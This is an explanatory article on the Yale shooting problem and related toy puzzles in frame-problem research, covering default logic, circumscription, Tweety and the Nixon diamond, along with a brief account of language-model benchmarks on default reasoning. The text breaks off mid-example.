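# The Yale shooting problem and the toy puzzles of frame problem research

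## Describing change in logic, and the frame problem

The Yale shooting problem is a small puzzle in artificial intelligence about what follows from a description of a few actions. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale University, devised it in the mid-1980s to test the logics that researchers had built for everyday reasoning. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment, and then fires it at a man called Fred, who was alive when the story began. People who hear this conclude that Fred dies. That conclusion did not follow in those logics, because they also allowed a course of events in which the gun comes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives.

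The Yale shooting problem belongs to a family of toy puzzles, about birds, parked cars and coloured blocks, that researchers used in the 1980s and 1990s to test their formalisms. Most of these puzzles stem from the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

### Situations, fluents and actions

In the late 1950s, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language. The program would decide what to do by deducing what it should do. One of his examples was getting to the airport. Such a deduction involves situations that do not exist yet and may never exist, so the language needs a way to describe them. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes supplied one, the situation calculus, in 1969.

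McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the user of the situation calculus states a few facts about a situation and deduces others. A situation can also be hypothetical. In one example, Mr Smith, who has been offered $250 for his car, can work out enough about the situation in which he has sold it to decide against selling.

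A fluent is a fact whose truth can change over time, such as "it is raining in Boston" or "block B is red". Formally it is a function that takes a situation and returns true or false. Actions lead from one situation to another, and the function Result names where they lead: Result(a, s) is the situation that comes about when someone performs action a in situation s. (The 1969 version also had a place for the person acting, which most of the toy puzzles drop.) In a notation that later became common, Holds(f, s) means that fluent f is true in situation s. Two sentences then describe what moving and painting do to a block x:

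Holds(At(x, l), Result(Move(x, l), s))

Holds(Colour(x, c), Result(Paint(x, c), s))

Effect axioms state what an action changes. For example, after a block is moved to location l, it is at l, and after it is painted colour c, it has colour c.

Suppose someone paints block A blue and then moves it to the garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* works through a nearly identical case. The effect axioms imply that A is in the garden, but not that it is still blue. A was blue after the painting, but neither axiom implies that moving a block preserves its colour, so both are satisfied in a world where moving a block bleaches it.

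McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem when they tried to prove that if one person looks up another's number in the phone book and dials it, the two will be in conversation. The proof failed because the premises did not guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the book, or that the other person was still at home. They added premises that guaranteed both, and admitted that these were ad hoc.

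Such additions are called frame axioms. One says that a block keeps its colour when somebody moves it, and another says that a block keeps its location when somebody paints it. Each is harmless, but a theory needs many of them. A domain with 10 actions and 20 fluents has 200 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes 2 fluents, 20 of the pairs are effects, and each of the other 180 needs a frame axiom. Adding another fluent that no action changes requires ten more axioms, one for each action.

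Programs could avoid the frame problem. STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the research institute SRI around 1970, gave each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and kept the rest of its database unchanged. This worked, but the principle that everything else stays the same was built into the program rather than stated in the logic. Researchers who wanted the logic itself to support the reasoning had to find a sentence or rule with the same effect.

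### Why a revisable rule needs a different logic

Researchers wanted to formalize the principle of inertia, that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. The "unless" is difficult to express in classical logic, which is monotonic. If a set of sentences T implies B, then T together with any further sentence A still implies B, so adding premises can never remove a conclusion.

A frame axiom might state that moving a block does not change its colour. Suppose somebody moves a red block into a pot of green paint, an exception the axiom's author had not foreseen. Adding a sentence that says the block comes out green does not cancel the old conclusion that it stays red. Both conclusions now follow, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The author has to add the paint pot to the axiom as an exception, and then do the same for each new accident, without ever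 reaching a complete list.

Classical logic can express "nothing else changes" if whoever writes the axioms declares a list of causes complete, as Raymond Reiter's later successor state axioms do. But a classical axiom cannot hold provisionally and give way when a new sentence is added.

A logic is nonmonotonic if adding a premise can remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a general method for constructing such a logic. A model of a theory is a way things could be that makes all the theory's sentences true. In classical logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every model of the premises. In a logic built by this method, some models are preferred, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all the preferred ones. Adding a premise can change which models are preferred, so a conclusion that followed before may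 no longer follow.

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes sketched a rule by which "normally φ" and "φ is consistent with what has been said so far" together yield "probably φ", but warned that the idea might prove useless. Sandewall (2006), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, recalls building an operator called "unless" into a programming system in 1967, and claims that his contribution to a 1971 workshop contained the first default rule aimed at the frame problem. Nonmonotonic reasoning took its established forms in 1980, in papers by McDermott and Jon Doyle, by Reiter and by McCarthy.

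The obvious alternative way to hold a belief provisionally is to give it a numerical probability. McCarthy and Hayes rejected this as a general method because people seldom have the numbers, and because it was unclear how to assign numbers to sentences containing "all" or "some" in a way that matched anyone's actual confidence. But by the end of the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probabilistic reasoning had become practical and, for many applications, clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic.

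### Default rules and extensions

Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, the report version of his 1980 paper, treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has the form

α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

and licenses the conclusion γ (the consequent) if α (the prerequisite) is believed and each of the β's (the justifications) is consistent with what is believed. Inertia becomes a single rule, which applies to every fluent, action and situation:

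Holds(f, s) : Holds(f, Result(a, s)) / Holds(f, Result(a, s))

If a fluent f holds now, and it is consistent to suppose that f will hold after the action, we conclude that it will. A companion rule does the same for false fluents.

There is a circle in this. Whether a default applies depends on the final set of beliefs, and the final set of beliefs depends on which defaults apply. Reiter's way out was to guess the final set first and then check the guess. In the formulation of *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*, a later exposition, a theory consists of a set of facts F and a set of defaults D. For any guess S, let G(S) be the smallest set of sentences that

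- contains F,
- contains all its own logical consequences, and
- contains the consequent of every default in D whose prerequisite is in G(S) and whose justifications S does not contradict, meaning that S does not contain the negation of any of them.

A set E is an extension of the theory if G(E) = E. This means that if we assume E when checking consistency, and derive everything that the facts and defaults then allow, we get exactly E.

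An example with two blocks illustrates the definition. In the initial situation S0, block A is on the table and block B is red. Someone moves A to the shelf, which results in the situation S1 = Result(Move(A, Shelf), S0). The facts F include the effect axiom for moving and the constraint that a block is in only one place at a time.

For the fluent Red(B), the prerequisite of the inertia default is among the facts, and nothing implies that B is not red in S1, so the default yields the conclusion that B is still red. For At(A, Table), the prerequisite is also among the facts, but the justification fails. The effect axiom puts A on the shelf, and the constraint implies that A is then not on the table, so the default does not apply. There is therefore only one extension, which is the intended one.

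A guessed set of beliefs S is ruled out if G(S) differs from it. Suppose S contains the belief that B is no longer red in S1. This blocks the default for B's colour, but no fact or other default supports the loss of colour, so G(S) does not contain that belief and differs from S. If S instead contains nothing about B's colour in S1, the default applies and G(S) contains the sentence that B is red, so the two sets again differ. Conclusions can also be revised without rewriting any axiom. If we add to F the observation that B is no longer red in S1, because paint splashed on it, the conclusion that B is red no longer follows.

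The definition does not guarantee that a theory has exactly one extension. Two defaults can each prevent the other from applying, and the theory may then have two extensions, each coherent and complete in itself. This happens in the Yale shooting problem but not in the blocks example.

### Circumscription and minimal models

McCarthy based his method on a habit he ascribed to both people and intelligent programs. *Circumscription* (McCarthy 1980) describes it as jumping to the conclusion that the objects one can show to have a property are the only objects that have it. Circumscribing a predicate means assuming that it holds of as few objects as the axioms permit. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy 1984; journal version 1986) then proposed putting nearly all default knowledge into one predicate, *ab* for "abnormal", and circumscribing that.

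For the frame problem the key sentence says that a fluent which holds, and which is not abnormal with respect to an action, still holds after it:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

This is the general form in which the later debate discusses McCarthy's frame axiom. McCarthy himself wrote one axiom for the location of blocks and another for their colour. On its own the sentence is ordinary classical logic, and a feeble piece of it, since anything might be abnormal. The strength comes from circumscription. Write A(Ab, Holds) for the conjunction of all the axioms. Circumscribing Ab while letting Holds vary gives

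A(Ab, Holds) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀Holds′ [ A(Ab′, Holds′) ∧ ∀z (Ab′(z) → Ab(z)) → ∀z (Ab′(z) ↔ Ab(z)) ]

where z stands for a triple of fluent, action and situation. The first part asserts the axioms. The rest compares Ab with every possible rival Ab′: if the rival also satisfies the axioms, with the facts in each situation adjusted to suit, and if it counts nothing as abnormal that Ab does not, then it is the same as Ab. No rival gets by with strictly less abnormality. The models that satisfy the whole formula are the minimal models, and circumscription accepts what is true in all of them.

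In the two-block example, A is on the shelf after the move, so At(A, Table) no longer holds, and the frame axiom makes that fluent abnormal with respect to the move in every model. In some models B also loses its colour, which makes Red(B) abnormal too. Those models have all the abnormalities of the model where B stays red, plus one more, so they are not minimal. B is therefore red in every minimal model, as it should be.

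The minimization must allow Holds to vary. If the facts of each situation were held fixed, a model in which B had turned green could be compared only with other models in which B had turned green. Red(B) has to be abnormal in all of these, so the green model would be minimal among them. McCarthy compared the choice of what to vary to a minimization problem in calculus, where some quantities vary and others are parameters held fixed.

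McCarthy's own blocks axioms were more ambitious than this example. In them, a move succeeds only by default and can fail if something stands on the block, if the destination is occupied or if the block is too heavy. Two defaults therefore conflict whenever somebody moves a block, since inertia would keep it where it is and the effect axiom would put it somewhere else. Minimization alone cannot choose between a block that moved abnormally and a move that abnormally failed. So McCarthy added a sentence declaring that a block's location is abnormal with respect to moving that block. Inertia for that fluent is then lost in any case, and minimizing the remaining abnormalities gives a model in which the move succeeds. He wrote that the resulting set of axioms "solves the frame problem" for blocks that can be moved and painted.

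The two methods often give the same results, but Reiter's consistency checks are statements about a theory, made from outside it, while circumscription is a single formula of second-order logic, which can quantify over predicates. McCarthy considered it an advantage that the reasoning stays inside the logic. The version with one *ab* predicate compares models by whether one set of abnormalities contains the other, not by how many abnormalities each has. A model with one abnormality is preferred to a model with that same abnormality and another, but not to a model with one *different* abnormality. If neither set contains the other, both models can be minimal. Circumscription therefore rules out the unwanted models only if they always contain some surplus abnormality, as the one with the green block does and the one in the shooting story does not.

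### The philosophers' frame problem

Philosophers took over the name for a broader problem about relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The designers' next robot deduces the side effects of its plans, and is still working through irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. A third, built to ignore whatever is irrelevant, is still listing the things to ignore. Dennett apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for appropriating their term. Jerry Fodor asked how a machine could tell which of its beliefs to reconsider after acting, since any of them might turn out to matter, and compared this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. He also questioned the assumption of inertia, that most things stay the same. If every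 particle in the universe is called a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, then flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of facts, so whether the assumption holds depends on the choice of fluents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved, but the question of relevance remains a threat for philosophers who take thinking to be computation over sentences. Toy puzzles about guns and blocks do not address that question, because whoever writes them has already picked out the few fluents that matter.

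## Tweety, Nixon and rules with exceptions

Inertia is one rule with exceptions, and "birds fly" is another. Researchers also tested their logics on puzzles about rules like "birds fly". Nothing changes over time in these puzzles, so they need no situations or actions. They contain a few classes, a few rules about what members of each class are typically like, and an individual to whom two conflicting rules apply.

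### Tweety

Birds fly, penguins are birds, penguins do not fly, and Tweety is a penguin. People who hear this conclude that Tweety does not fly. In default logic the facts are

Penguin(Tweety)

∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x))

and the two rules about flying become defaults:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

Penguin(x) : ¬Flies(x) / ¬Flies(x)

The puzzle arises only if "penguins do not fly" is a default. If it were a strict rule, it would imply that Tweety does not fly, and the default that birds fly could not apply. But someone who wants to allow for an occasional flying penguin, such as one in a cartoon, will make it a default too.

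Since penguins are birds, the prerequisites of both defaults hold. Suppose we guess that Tweety flies. This is consistent with the justification of the bird default, which then yields Flies(Tweety), but it contradicts the justification of the penguin default, which therefore does not apply. The facts and defaults yield exactly what we guessed, so the guess is an extension. If we guess instead that Tweety does not fly, only the penguin default applies, and that guess is also an extension. The theory therefore has two extensions, and Reiter's definition gives no reason to prefer the one in which Tweety does not fly.

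Circumscription runs into the same difficulty. Its version of the rules is

Bird(x) ∧ ¬AbBird(x) → Flies(x)

Penguin(x) ∧ ¬AbPenguin(x) → ¬Flies(x)

Tweety must be abnormal either as a bird or as a penguin. In one minimal model, Tweety is an abnormal bird and does not fly, while in another, Tweety is an abnormal penguin and flies. Each model has an abnormality the other lacks, so both count as minimal.

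### Restoring the intended answer

The most direct repair names the exception in the general rule:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Flies(x)

This default applies only if we can consistently suppose that the bird is not a penguin. Tweety is a penguin, so only the penguin default applies, and one extension remains. If we know only that something is a bird, we still conclude that it flies.

Reiter and Criscuolo (1981), in *On Interacting Defaults*, found that the rules they needed to stop defaults from interfering with each other follow a common pattern. They also found that theories with these rules may have no extension, whereas at least one always exists if every default has its own conclusion as its only justification, as in the original Tweety theory. Suppose that by default Ann comes to a party unless Bob does, Bob comes unless Carol does, and Carol comes unless Ann does. If we guess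 that only Ann comes, nothing stops the rule for Bob from applying, and it adds Bob. If we guess that Ann and Bob come, the rule for Ann no longer applies, so nothing supports her coming. Every other guess fails in a similar way, so there is no extension.

In *Default non-monotonic logic*, Mott thought such rules brought "much intricacy with rather little to show for it". His own bird example has a default that a bird is not an ostrich, and a flying rule that applies only to birds that are not ostriches. The same approach works for penguins and guarantees an extension. Oddly, though, if we know only that some bird does not fly, the theory implies by default that it is not a penguin.

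In circumscription, a separate axiom, Penguin(x) → AbBird(x), can state the exception. Tweety is then an abnormal bird in every model, so the minimal models do not make Tweety an abnormal penguin as well. McCarthy used the same device for blocks that somebody moves. AbBird has to concern only flying, because if "birds have wings" used the same predicate, the theory would no longer imply that penguins have wings. McCarthy therefore minimized the abnormality of separate aspects of a thing, so that a penguin can be abnormal in how it moves and normal in its anatomy.

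David Poole, then at the University of Waterloo, objected that anyone who names the exceptions to a general rule has to know all the rules that might override it. His *On the Comparison of Theories* (1985) proposed instead that the logic itself should prefer the more specific rule. Poole treated defaults as hypotheses that explain a conclusion. D₁, Bird(Tweety) → Flies(Tweety), explains why Tweety flies, and D₂, Penguin(Tweety) → ¬Flies(Tweety), explains why Tweety does not.

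To compare the two, Poole separated the necessary facts N, here that penguins are birds, from the facts that merely happen to hold, here that Tweety is a penguin. He then put other possible facts p in place of the latter. If D₁ explains g₁ and D₂ explains g₂, then D₁ is more general than D₂ if some p satisfies two conditions:

- N, p and D₁ together imply g₁, and
- N, p and D₂ together imply neither g₁ nor g₂.

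Let p be Bird(Tweety). With D₁, p implies that Tweety flies, and with D₂ it implies nothing about flying, so D₁ is more general. The reverse does not hold. Only two simple facts about Tweety let D₂ imply that Tweety does not fly. One is Penguin(Tweety), but it also makes Tweety a bird, so D₁ yields a conclusion too. The other is ¬Flies(Tweety), which is the conclusion itself and follows under either hypothesis. D₂ is therefore strictly more specific, and Poole's rule selects it.

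The method also works when the link between the classes is itself a default. University students are typically adults, adults typically have jobs, and university students typically do not. Poole's comparison favours the conclusion that Fred, a student, has no job. The comparison can still fail when a conclusion depends on two separate points. Poole constructed a case in which one explanation is clearly more specific on each point, yet the comparison does not prefer it for the combined conclusion.

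A definition of specificity has to depend on how classes are related. Inheritance networks are diagrams in which arrows lead from individuals to classes and from classes to their typical properties. Scott Fahlman's NETL system (1979) preferred the conclusion with the shortest path. The path from Tweety through "penguin" to "does not fly" has two steps, and the path through "penguin" and "bird" to "flies" has three, so NETL reaches the right answer. But adding a true, redundant arrow from Tweety to "bird" creates a two-step path to "flies", and the two conclusions tie. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason made this point in *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987) with an elephant called Clyde. Elephants are grey, royal elephants are not, and the network lists Clyde both as a royal elephant and, redundantly, as an elephant. A sound method lets a subclass override its superclass however long the paths are.

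The remaining repair is prioritized circumscription, also described in McCarthy's paper on the *ab* predicate, which minimizes some abnormalities before others. For Tweety, we minimize AbPenguin first and AbBird second. A model M is then preferable to a model N if the set of things satisfying AbPenguin in M is a proper subset of the set in N, or if those sets are the same and the set satisfying AbBird in M is a proper subset of the set in N. The model with an abnormal bird is now preferable to the model with an abnormal penguin, so Tweety does not fly. Whoever writes the axioms has to supply the ranking, and the reverse ranking would imply that penguins fly.

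### The Nixon diamond

Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If we draw this as a network, with Nixon at the bottom, the two groups at the sides and pacifism at the top, it has the shape of a diamond. The defaults are

Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : ¬Pacifist(x) / ¬Pacifist(x)

Both prerequisites hold for Nixon. Applying either default blocks the other, so there are again two extensions, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

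Under Reiter's definition, the Nixon problem has the same form as the Tweety problem. But in the Tweety problem every penguin is a bird, which gives a reason to prefer the penguin rule. The Nixon problem has no rule that all Quakers are Republicans or that all Republicans are Quakers. In Poole's comparison, the possible fact that Nixon is a Quaker makes one explanation more general, and the possible fact that he is a Republican makes the other more general, so neither is preferred.

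Two extensions are therefore the right result for Nixon. The premises give no grounds for deciding whether he is a pacifist, and a logic that produced an answer would add information they do not contain. For Tweety, the premises do settle whether the bird flies, so the extension with a flying penguin is a mistake.

The Nixon diamond can also be used to test repairs to the Tweety example. A repair should rule out the possibility that Tweety, a penguin, flies, without deciding whether Nixon was a pacifist. Ranking abnormalities can fail this test, because an author who ranks Quakers above Republicans has chosen the answer. Haugh reported in *Tractable Theories of Multiple Defeasible Inheritance in Ordinary Nonmonotonic Logics* that a general treatment of inheritance suggested by McCarthy gave unintuitive results on networks of this type.

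### Sceptical and credulous inference

A reasoner who accepts that the Nixon story has two extensions still has to decide what to believe. A credulous reasoner draws as many conclusions as possible by accepting one whole extension, and so may conclude that Nixon was a pacifist or that he was not, but not both together. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion where the evidence conflicts, and so leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

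A simple way to define sceptical inference is to accept whatever belongs to every extension. This can yield conclusions even when the extensions conflict. Suppose that Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, nobody is both, and doves and hawks are both politically active. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, but he is politically active in both, so a sceptic concludes that he is politically active. Circumscription is sceptical in the same sense, because a conclusion follows only if it is true in all minimal models.

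Sceptics can also build up a single set of conclusions, leaving out whatever meets an equally good counterargument. *A Skeptical Theory of Inheritance in Nonmonotonic Semantic Networks* (Horty, Thomason and Touretzky, 1987) takes this approach. It avoids generating all the extensions, but it can give different answers from comparing them.

### Where researchers disagreed

By 1987, several precise theories of inheritance handled Clyde and Nixon correctly but contradicted each other on larger networks. Touretzky and two colleagues sorted the disagreements into four groups. Touretzky had himself published a credulous theory, and the three of them had just published the sceptical one.

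One disagreement is about how far doubt should spread. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, football fans typically are not, and Nixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a football fan. The sceptical theory of Horty and colleagues leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist. That leaves no argument to counter the one from football, and under the theory he is therefore not anti-military. But Nixon may be a pacifist, and so may be anti-military, which seems a reason to leave that question open too. A sceptic who accepts only what all the extensions share does leave it open.

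Another concerns the direction of inference. If properties flow down from a class to its subclasses, whatever a credulous reasoner decides about a class must also hold for its subclass, unless the network contains an exception. If arguments build from the bottom up, the reasoner can resolve the same conflict differently for the class and the subclass, so there can be four extensions where the downward view yields two.

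The sharpest disagreement is about when one rule overrides another. Suppose that elephants are typically grey, royal elephants typically are not, and Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Erik Sandewall argued that Clyde is clearly not grey, because African elephants are grey only because they are elephants, and the rule for royal elephants overrides the rule for elephants. Touretzky's earlier theory was stricter about when a rule could be overridden and treated the case as ambiguous. Sandewall's answer seems right for Clyde, but Touretzky and colleagues were much less sure about another example with the same structure. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically do not. Sandewall's rule implies that George does not drink beer, but marines might drink a great deal more than other men.

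A theory based only on the shape of a network must treat Clyde and George alike. If the intended answers differ, they depend on knowledge about elephants and marines that the network does not contain.

The fourth disagreement was about consistency. A network might contain both the rule that elephants are typically grey and the rule that they are typically not grey. Default logic allows this and may even classify some elephants as grey and others as not grey. Under Touretzky's theory, such a network is inconsistent, because it makes no sense to believe both things about the typical elephant.

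Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best theory of inheritance. The question was still open five years later, when *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson, 1992) examined difficulties that appear even in quite simple diagrams.

### Puzzles with and without an agreed answer

A puzzle can test a theory only if people agree on its answer. A theory is wrong if it implies that Tweety flies, or if it implies that Nixon was or was not a pacifist. People do not agree on whether George drinks beer, so a theory that implies he abstains has not failed a test. Such a case can still show how two theories differ, which is why Sandewall suggested a catalogue of problematic networks, a forerunner of later published lists of benchmark problems.

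Part of the agreement has a statistical explanation. If most birds fly and most penguins do not, a creature we know only to be a penguin probably does not fly. Separate figures for Quakers and Republicans do not determine how many Quaker Republicans are pacifists, and the same problem arises with marine chaplains. Strictly, it also arises with royal African elephants. We are confident about Clyde because we assume that being African makes no difference to a royal elephant's colour. But "typically" cannot just mean "in most cases". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) point out in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are. They also cite experiments by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in which people often resisted default conclusions about an individual they knew to be an exception to some other rule.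 Agreement among logicians is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how people in general reason.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken put 20 such patterns of inference, including Tweety and the Nixon diamond, to 28 language models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and based overall scores on 15 uncontroversial patterns. With yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and ten models scored below 60%. Some of this success may reflect a habit of answering yes. On the simplest pattern, from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies", the models averaged 80.5% when asked whether the conclusion follows by default, but only 25% when asked whether it follows deductively, which it does not. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine newer or comparable models in 900 conversations that added one fact at a time about invented classes. The classes formed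 chains and trees, in which each class has one parent, so cases like George's could not arise. On default rules, when a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model correctly withdrew it only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones, but the gap fell to about 1 point when the model reasoned at length before answering.

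## The Yale shooting problem step by step

Like the Tweety story, the shooting story has an unwanted second outcome, but preferring the more specific rule does not remove it.

Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), used the story to check whether nonmonotonic logics give the conclusions people expect. In their view, logicians had studied the technical properties of these logics, other researchers had used default rules informally, and very few had asked whether the two matched. They chose a task they called temporal projection, which researchers had long assumed nonmonotonic logic would handle. The task is to work out what is true after a series of events, given some facts about the initial situation and the effects of those events.

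### The axioms and the story

The theory consists of four axioms, which hold for every fluent f, action a and situation s:

1. Holds(Alive, S0)
2. Holds(Loaded, Result(Load, s))
3. Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ Holds(Dead, Result(Shoot, s))
4. Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

Fred is alive at the start, and the gun is loaded after anyone loads it. If someone fires the loaded gun, Fred is dead afterwards, and the fluent Alive is abnormal with respect to that shot. Axiom 4 is McCarthy's frame axiom. Hanks and McDermott also assumed that Fred is always either alive or dead, never both.

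Someone then loads the gun, waits and shoots, which gives three further situations:

S1 = Result(Load, S0)

S2 = Result(Wait, S1)

S3 = Result(Shoot, S2)

No axiom mentions Wait. Hanks and McDermott intended it as a period in which nothing of interest happens and whatever was true before remains true.

The four axioms alone imply that Fred is alive in S0 and the gun is loaded in S1, but they imply nothing about S2 or S3, because any fluent might be abnormal at any step. Circumscribing Ab was supposed to supply the missing conclusions.

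### Two minimal models

Every model of the story contains at least one abnormality. In S2 the gun is either loaded or unloaded. If it is loaded, axiom 3 makes Alive abnormal with respect to the shot. If it is unloaded, it stopped being loaded during the wait, and axiom 4 makes Loaded abnormal with respect to the wait. A model with only one of these abnormalities is therefore minimal, and there is one such model for each:

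| | S0 | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after the shot | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) |
| Anomalous model | alive | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) |

(The gun is still loaded at the end of the intended model because no axiom states that a shot empties it.)

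Circumscription rules out the model with the green block because that model has a surplus abnormality. It keeps both the intended model and the anomalous model because each has an abnormality that the other lacks.

Counting abnormalities would not separate the two models either, since each has one. (Axiom 3 also makes Alive abnormal with respect to a shot fired in S1, but nobody fires then, and both models share that abnormality.) In other stories, counting would favour the wrong model. Suppose Fred is standing at the start and a shot from a loaded gun also makes him fall. The intended model then has two abnormalities, because Fred stops being alive and stops standing, while the anomalous model still has one.

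In both models, Fred is alive in S1 and S2 and the gun is loaded in S1, so the circumscribed theory implies these facts. It implies nothing about S3 except the tautology that Fred is alive or dead.

### How the anomalous model arises

Hanks and McDermott built both models the same way. They went through the story one step at a time, assumed each fluent was normal unless they had already deduced otherwise, and worked out all the consequences before making the next assumption.

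To build the intended model, they began at S0 and worked forward. Nothing implies that loading the gun affects Fred, so he is alive in S1. Nothing implies that the wait affects Fred or the gun, so in S2 he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 then implies that Alive is abnormal with respect to the shot, so they could not assume otherwise, and Fred dies.

For the anomalous model, they began at the end and worked backward:

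- Assume that Alive is normal with respect to the shot: ¬Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2).
- By axiom 3, a loaded gun would have made it abnormal, so the gun is not loaded in S2.
- By axiom 2, the gun is loaded in S1.
- By axiom 4, a fluent that holds in S1 and fails to hold in S2 is abnormal with respect to the wait: Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1).

Fred is then normal at every step and survives. The second step uses axiom 3 in reverse, inferring the absence of the cause from the absence of the effect. This is valid because axiom 3 is an ordinary implication, and "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". The axiom's logical form does not encode a direction from cause to effect, although people read it as a description of how a shot brings about a death.

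### The same pair in default logic

The trouble does not come from circumscription in particular. In Reiter's default logic, Hanks and McDermott kept the four axioms as facts and replaced the minimization with one rule:

: ¬Ab(f, a, s) / ¬Ab(f, a, s)

The rule has no prerequisite, so only a belief in the abnormality itself can block it.

Suppose we guess a set of beliefs in which the gun came unloaded during the wait and everything else was normal. The guess contains Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1), so the default that would have kept the gun loaded does not apply. The default that the shot leaves Fred unharmed does apply, and together with the axioms it implies Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1). We can therefore derive exactly what we guessed from the facts and defaults, so the guess is an extension. In the blocks example, the guess that block B had lost its colour failed because nothing supported the loss, but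 here the default about Fred supports the unloading.

The intended outcome is also an extension, by the same argument in reverse. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic. In a longer report of October 1985, they had also replaced the situation calculus with a simplified version of McDermott's temporal logic, and the problem recurred in all three nonmonotonic logics.

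### Why specificity does not help

In the Tweety story, two different rules conflict, and one covers a subclass of the class the other covers. The shooting story has only one default rule, and two applications of it conflict. Applying it to Fred and the shot implies that the gun was abnormal during the wait, while applying it to the gun and the wait implies that Fred was abnormal at the shot. Neither application is more specific than the other, because waiting is not a kind of shooting and being loaded is not a kind of being alive.

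Prioritized circumscription gives the intended result for this story if we minimize the abnormalities of Loaded before those of Alive, since the gun then stays loaded and Fred dies. But the same ranking fails if, after the wait, someone orders Fred to empty the gun, which he will do if he is alive. It then favours a model in which Fred dies during the wait, because only then does the gun stay loaded. In both stories the intended model is the one in which nothing changes during the wait, so the priority has to depend on when something happens. Hanks and McDermott made the general point that the right preference orders individual combinations of fluent, event and situation, and that a ranking of predicates cannot express this.

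### The argument against the logics

Hanks and McDermott drew a conclusion about nonmonotonic logic as a whole from this example. They held that a logic represents a piece of reasoning only if its conclusions are the ones the reasoner would draw. They took the sceptical approach, which counts only statements found in every extension as conclusions. Reiter had held instead that a reasoner selects one extension and works within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott replied that default logic cannot pick out a single extension, so if one is sensible and another is not, someone outside the logic has to choose. They accepted that the Nixon diamond should have two extensions, and objected only to cases where one of the extensions is wrong.

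The next premise is that the failure is general, since it appeared in three logics and two ways of representing time. The third is that the logics fail because they have no means of preferring models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, which are the models people want. Yoav Shoham named this preference chronological minimality. Circumscription compares sets of abnormalities by inclusion, without regard to time, and Reiter's defaults have no way to give earlier applications precedence. Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning.

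That goes further than the evidence, because they had tested only one set of axioms. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), McCarthy wrote to them that he was surprised at the 1985 report's general pessimism on so little evidence. All three logics might handle the story if someone rewrote the axioms, for example by treating causes as objects that the axioms can mention. He argued that a definite negative result would have to identify a general property that the reasoning requires and logic-based systems lack.

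A reviewer of the journal version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), also called the claim of incapacity unproved, and pointed out that the result depends on how a situation is defined. Suppose a situation is just a pair of facts, such as "alive, loaded". That pair is then a situation whether or not it occurs in the story, and axiom 3 makes Alive abnormal there with respect to a shot in every model. The anomalous model now has this abnormality too, so its abnormality during the wait is an extra one. Minimization therefore rules out that model, and Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott had instead defined situations as intervals of time during which no fact changes.

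Still, something in the theory had to change. McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, described a similar example by Vladimir Lifschitz, who worked with him at Stanford. Someone first tries to put block A on block B, and then tries to put B on block C. A block can normally be moved, but not if something is on top of it. Write a1 and a2 for the success of the two attempts:

¬ab1 → a1

a1 → ¬a2

¬ab2 → a2

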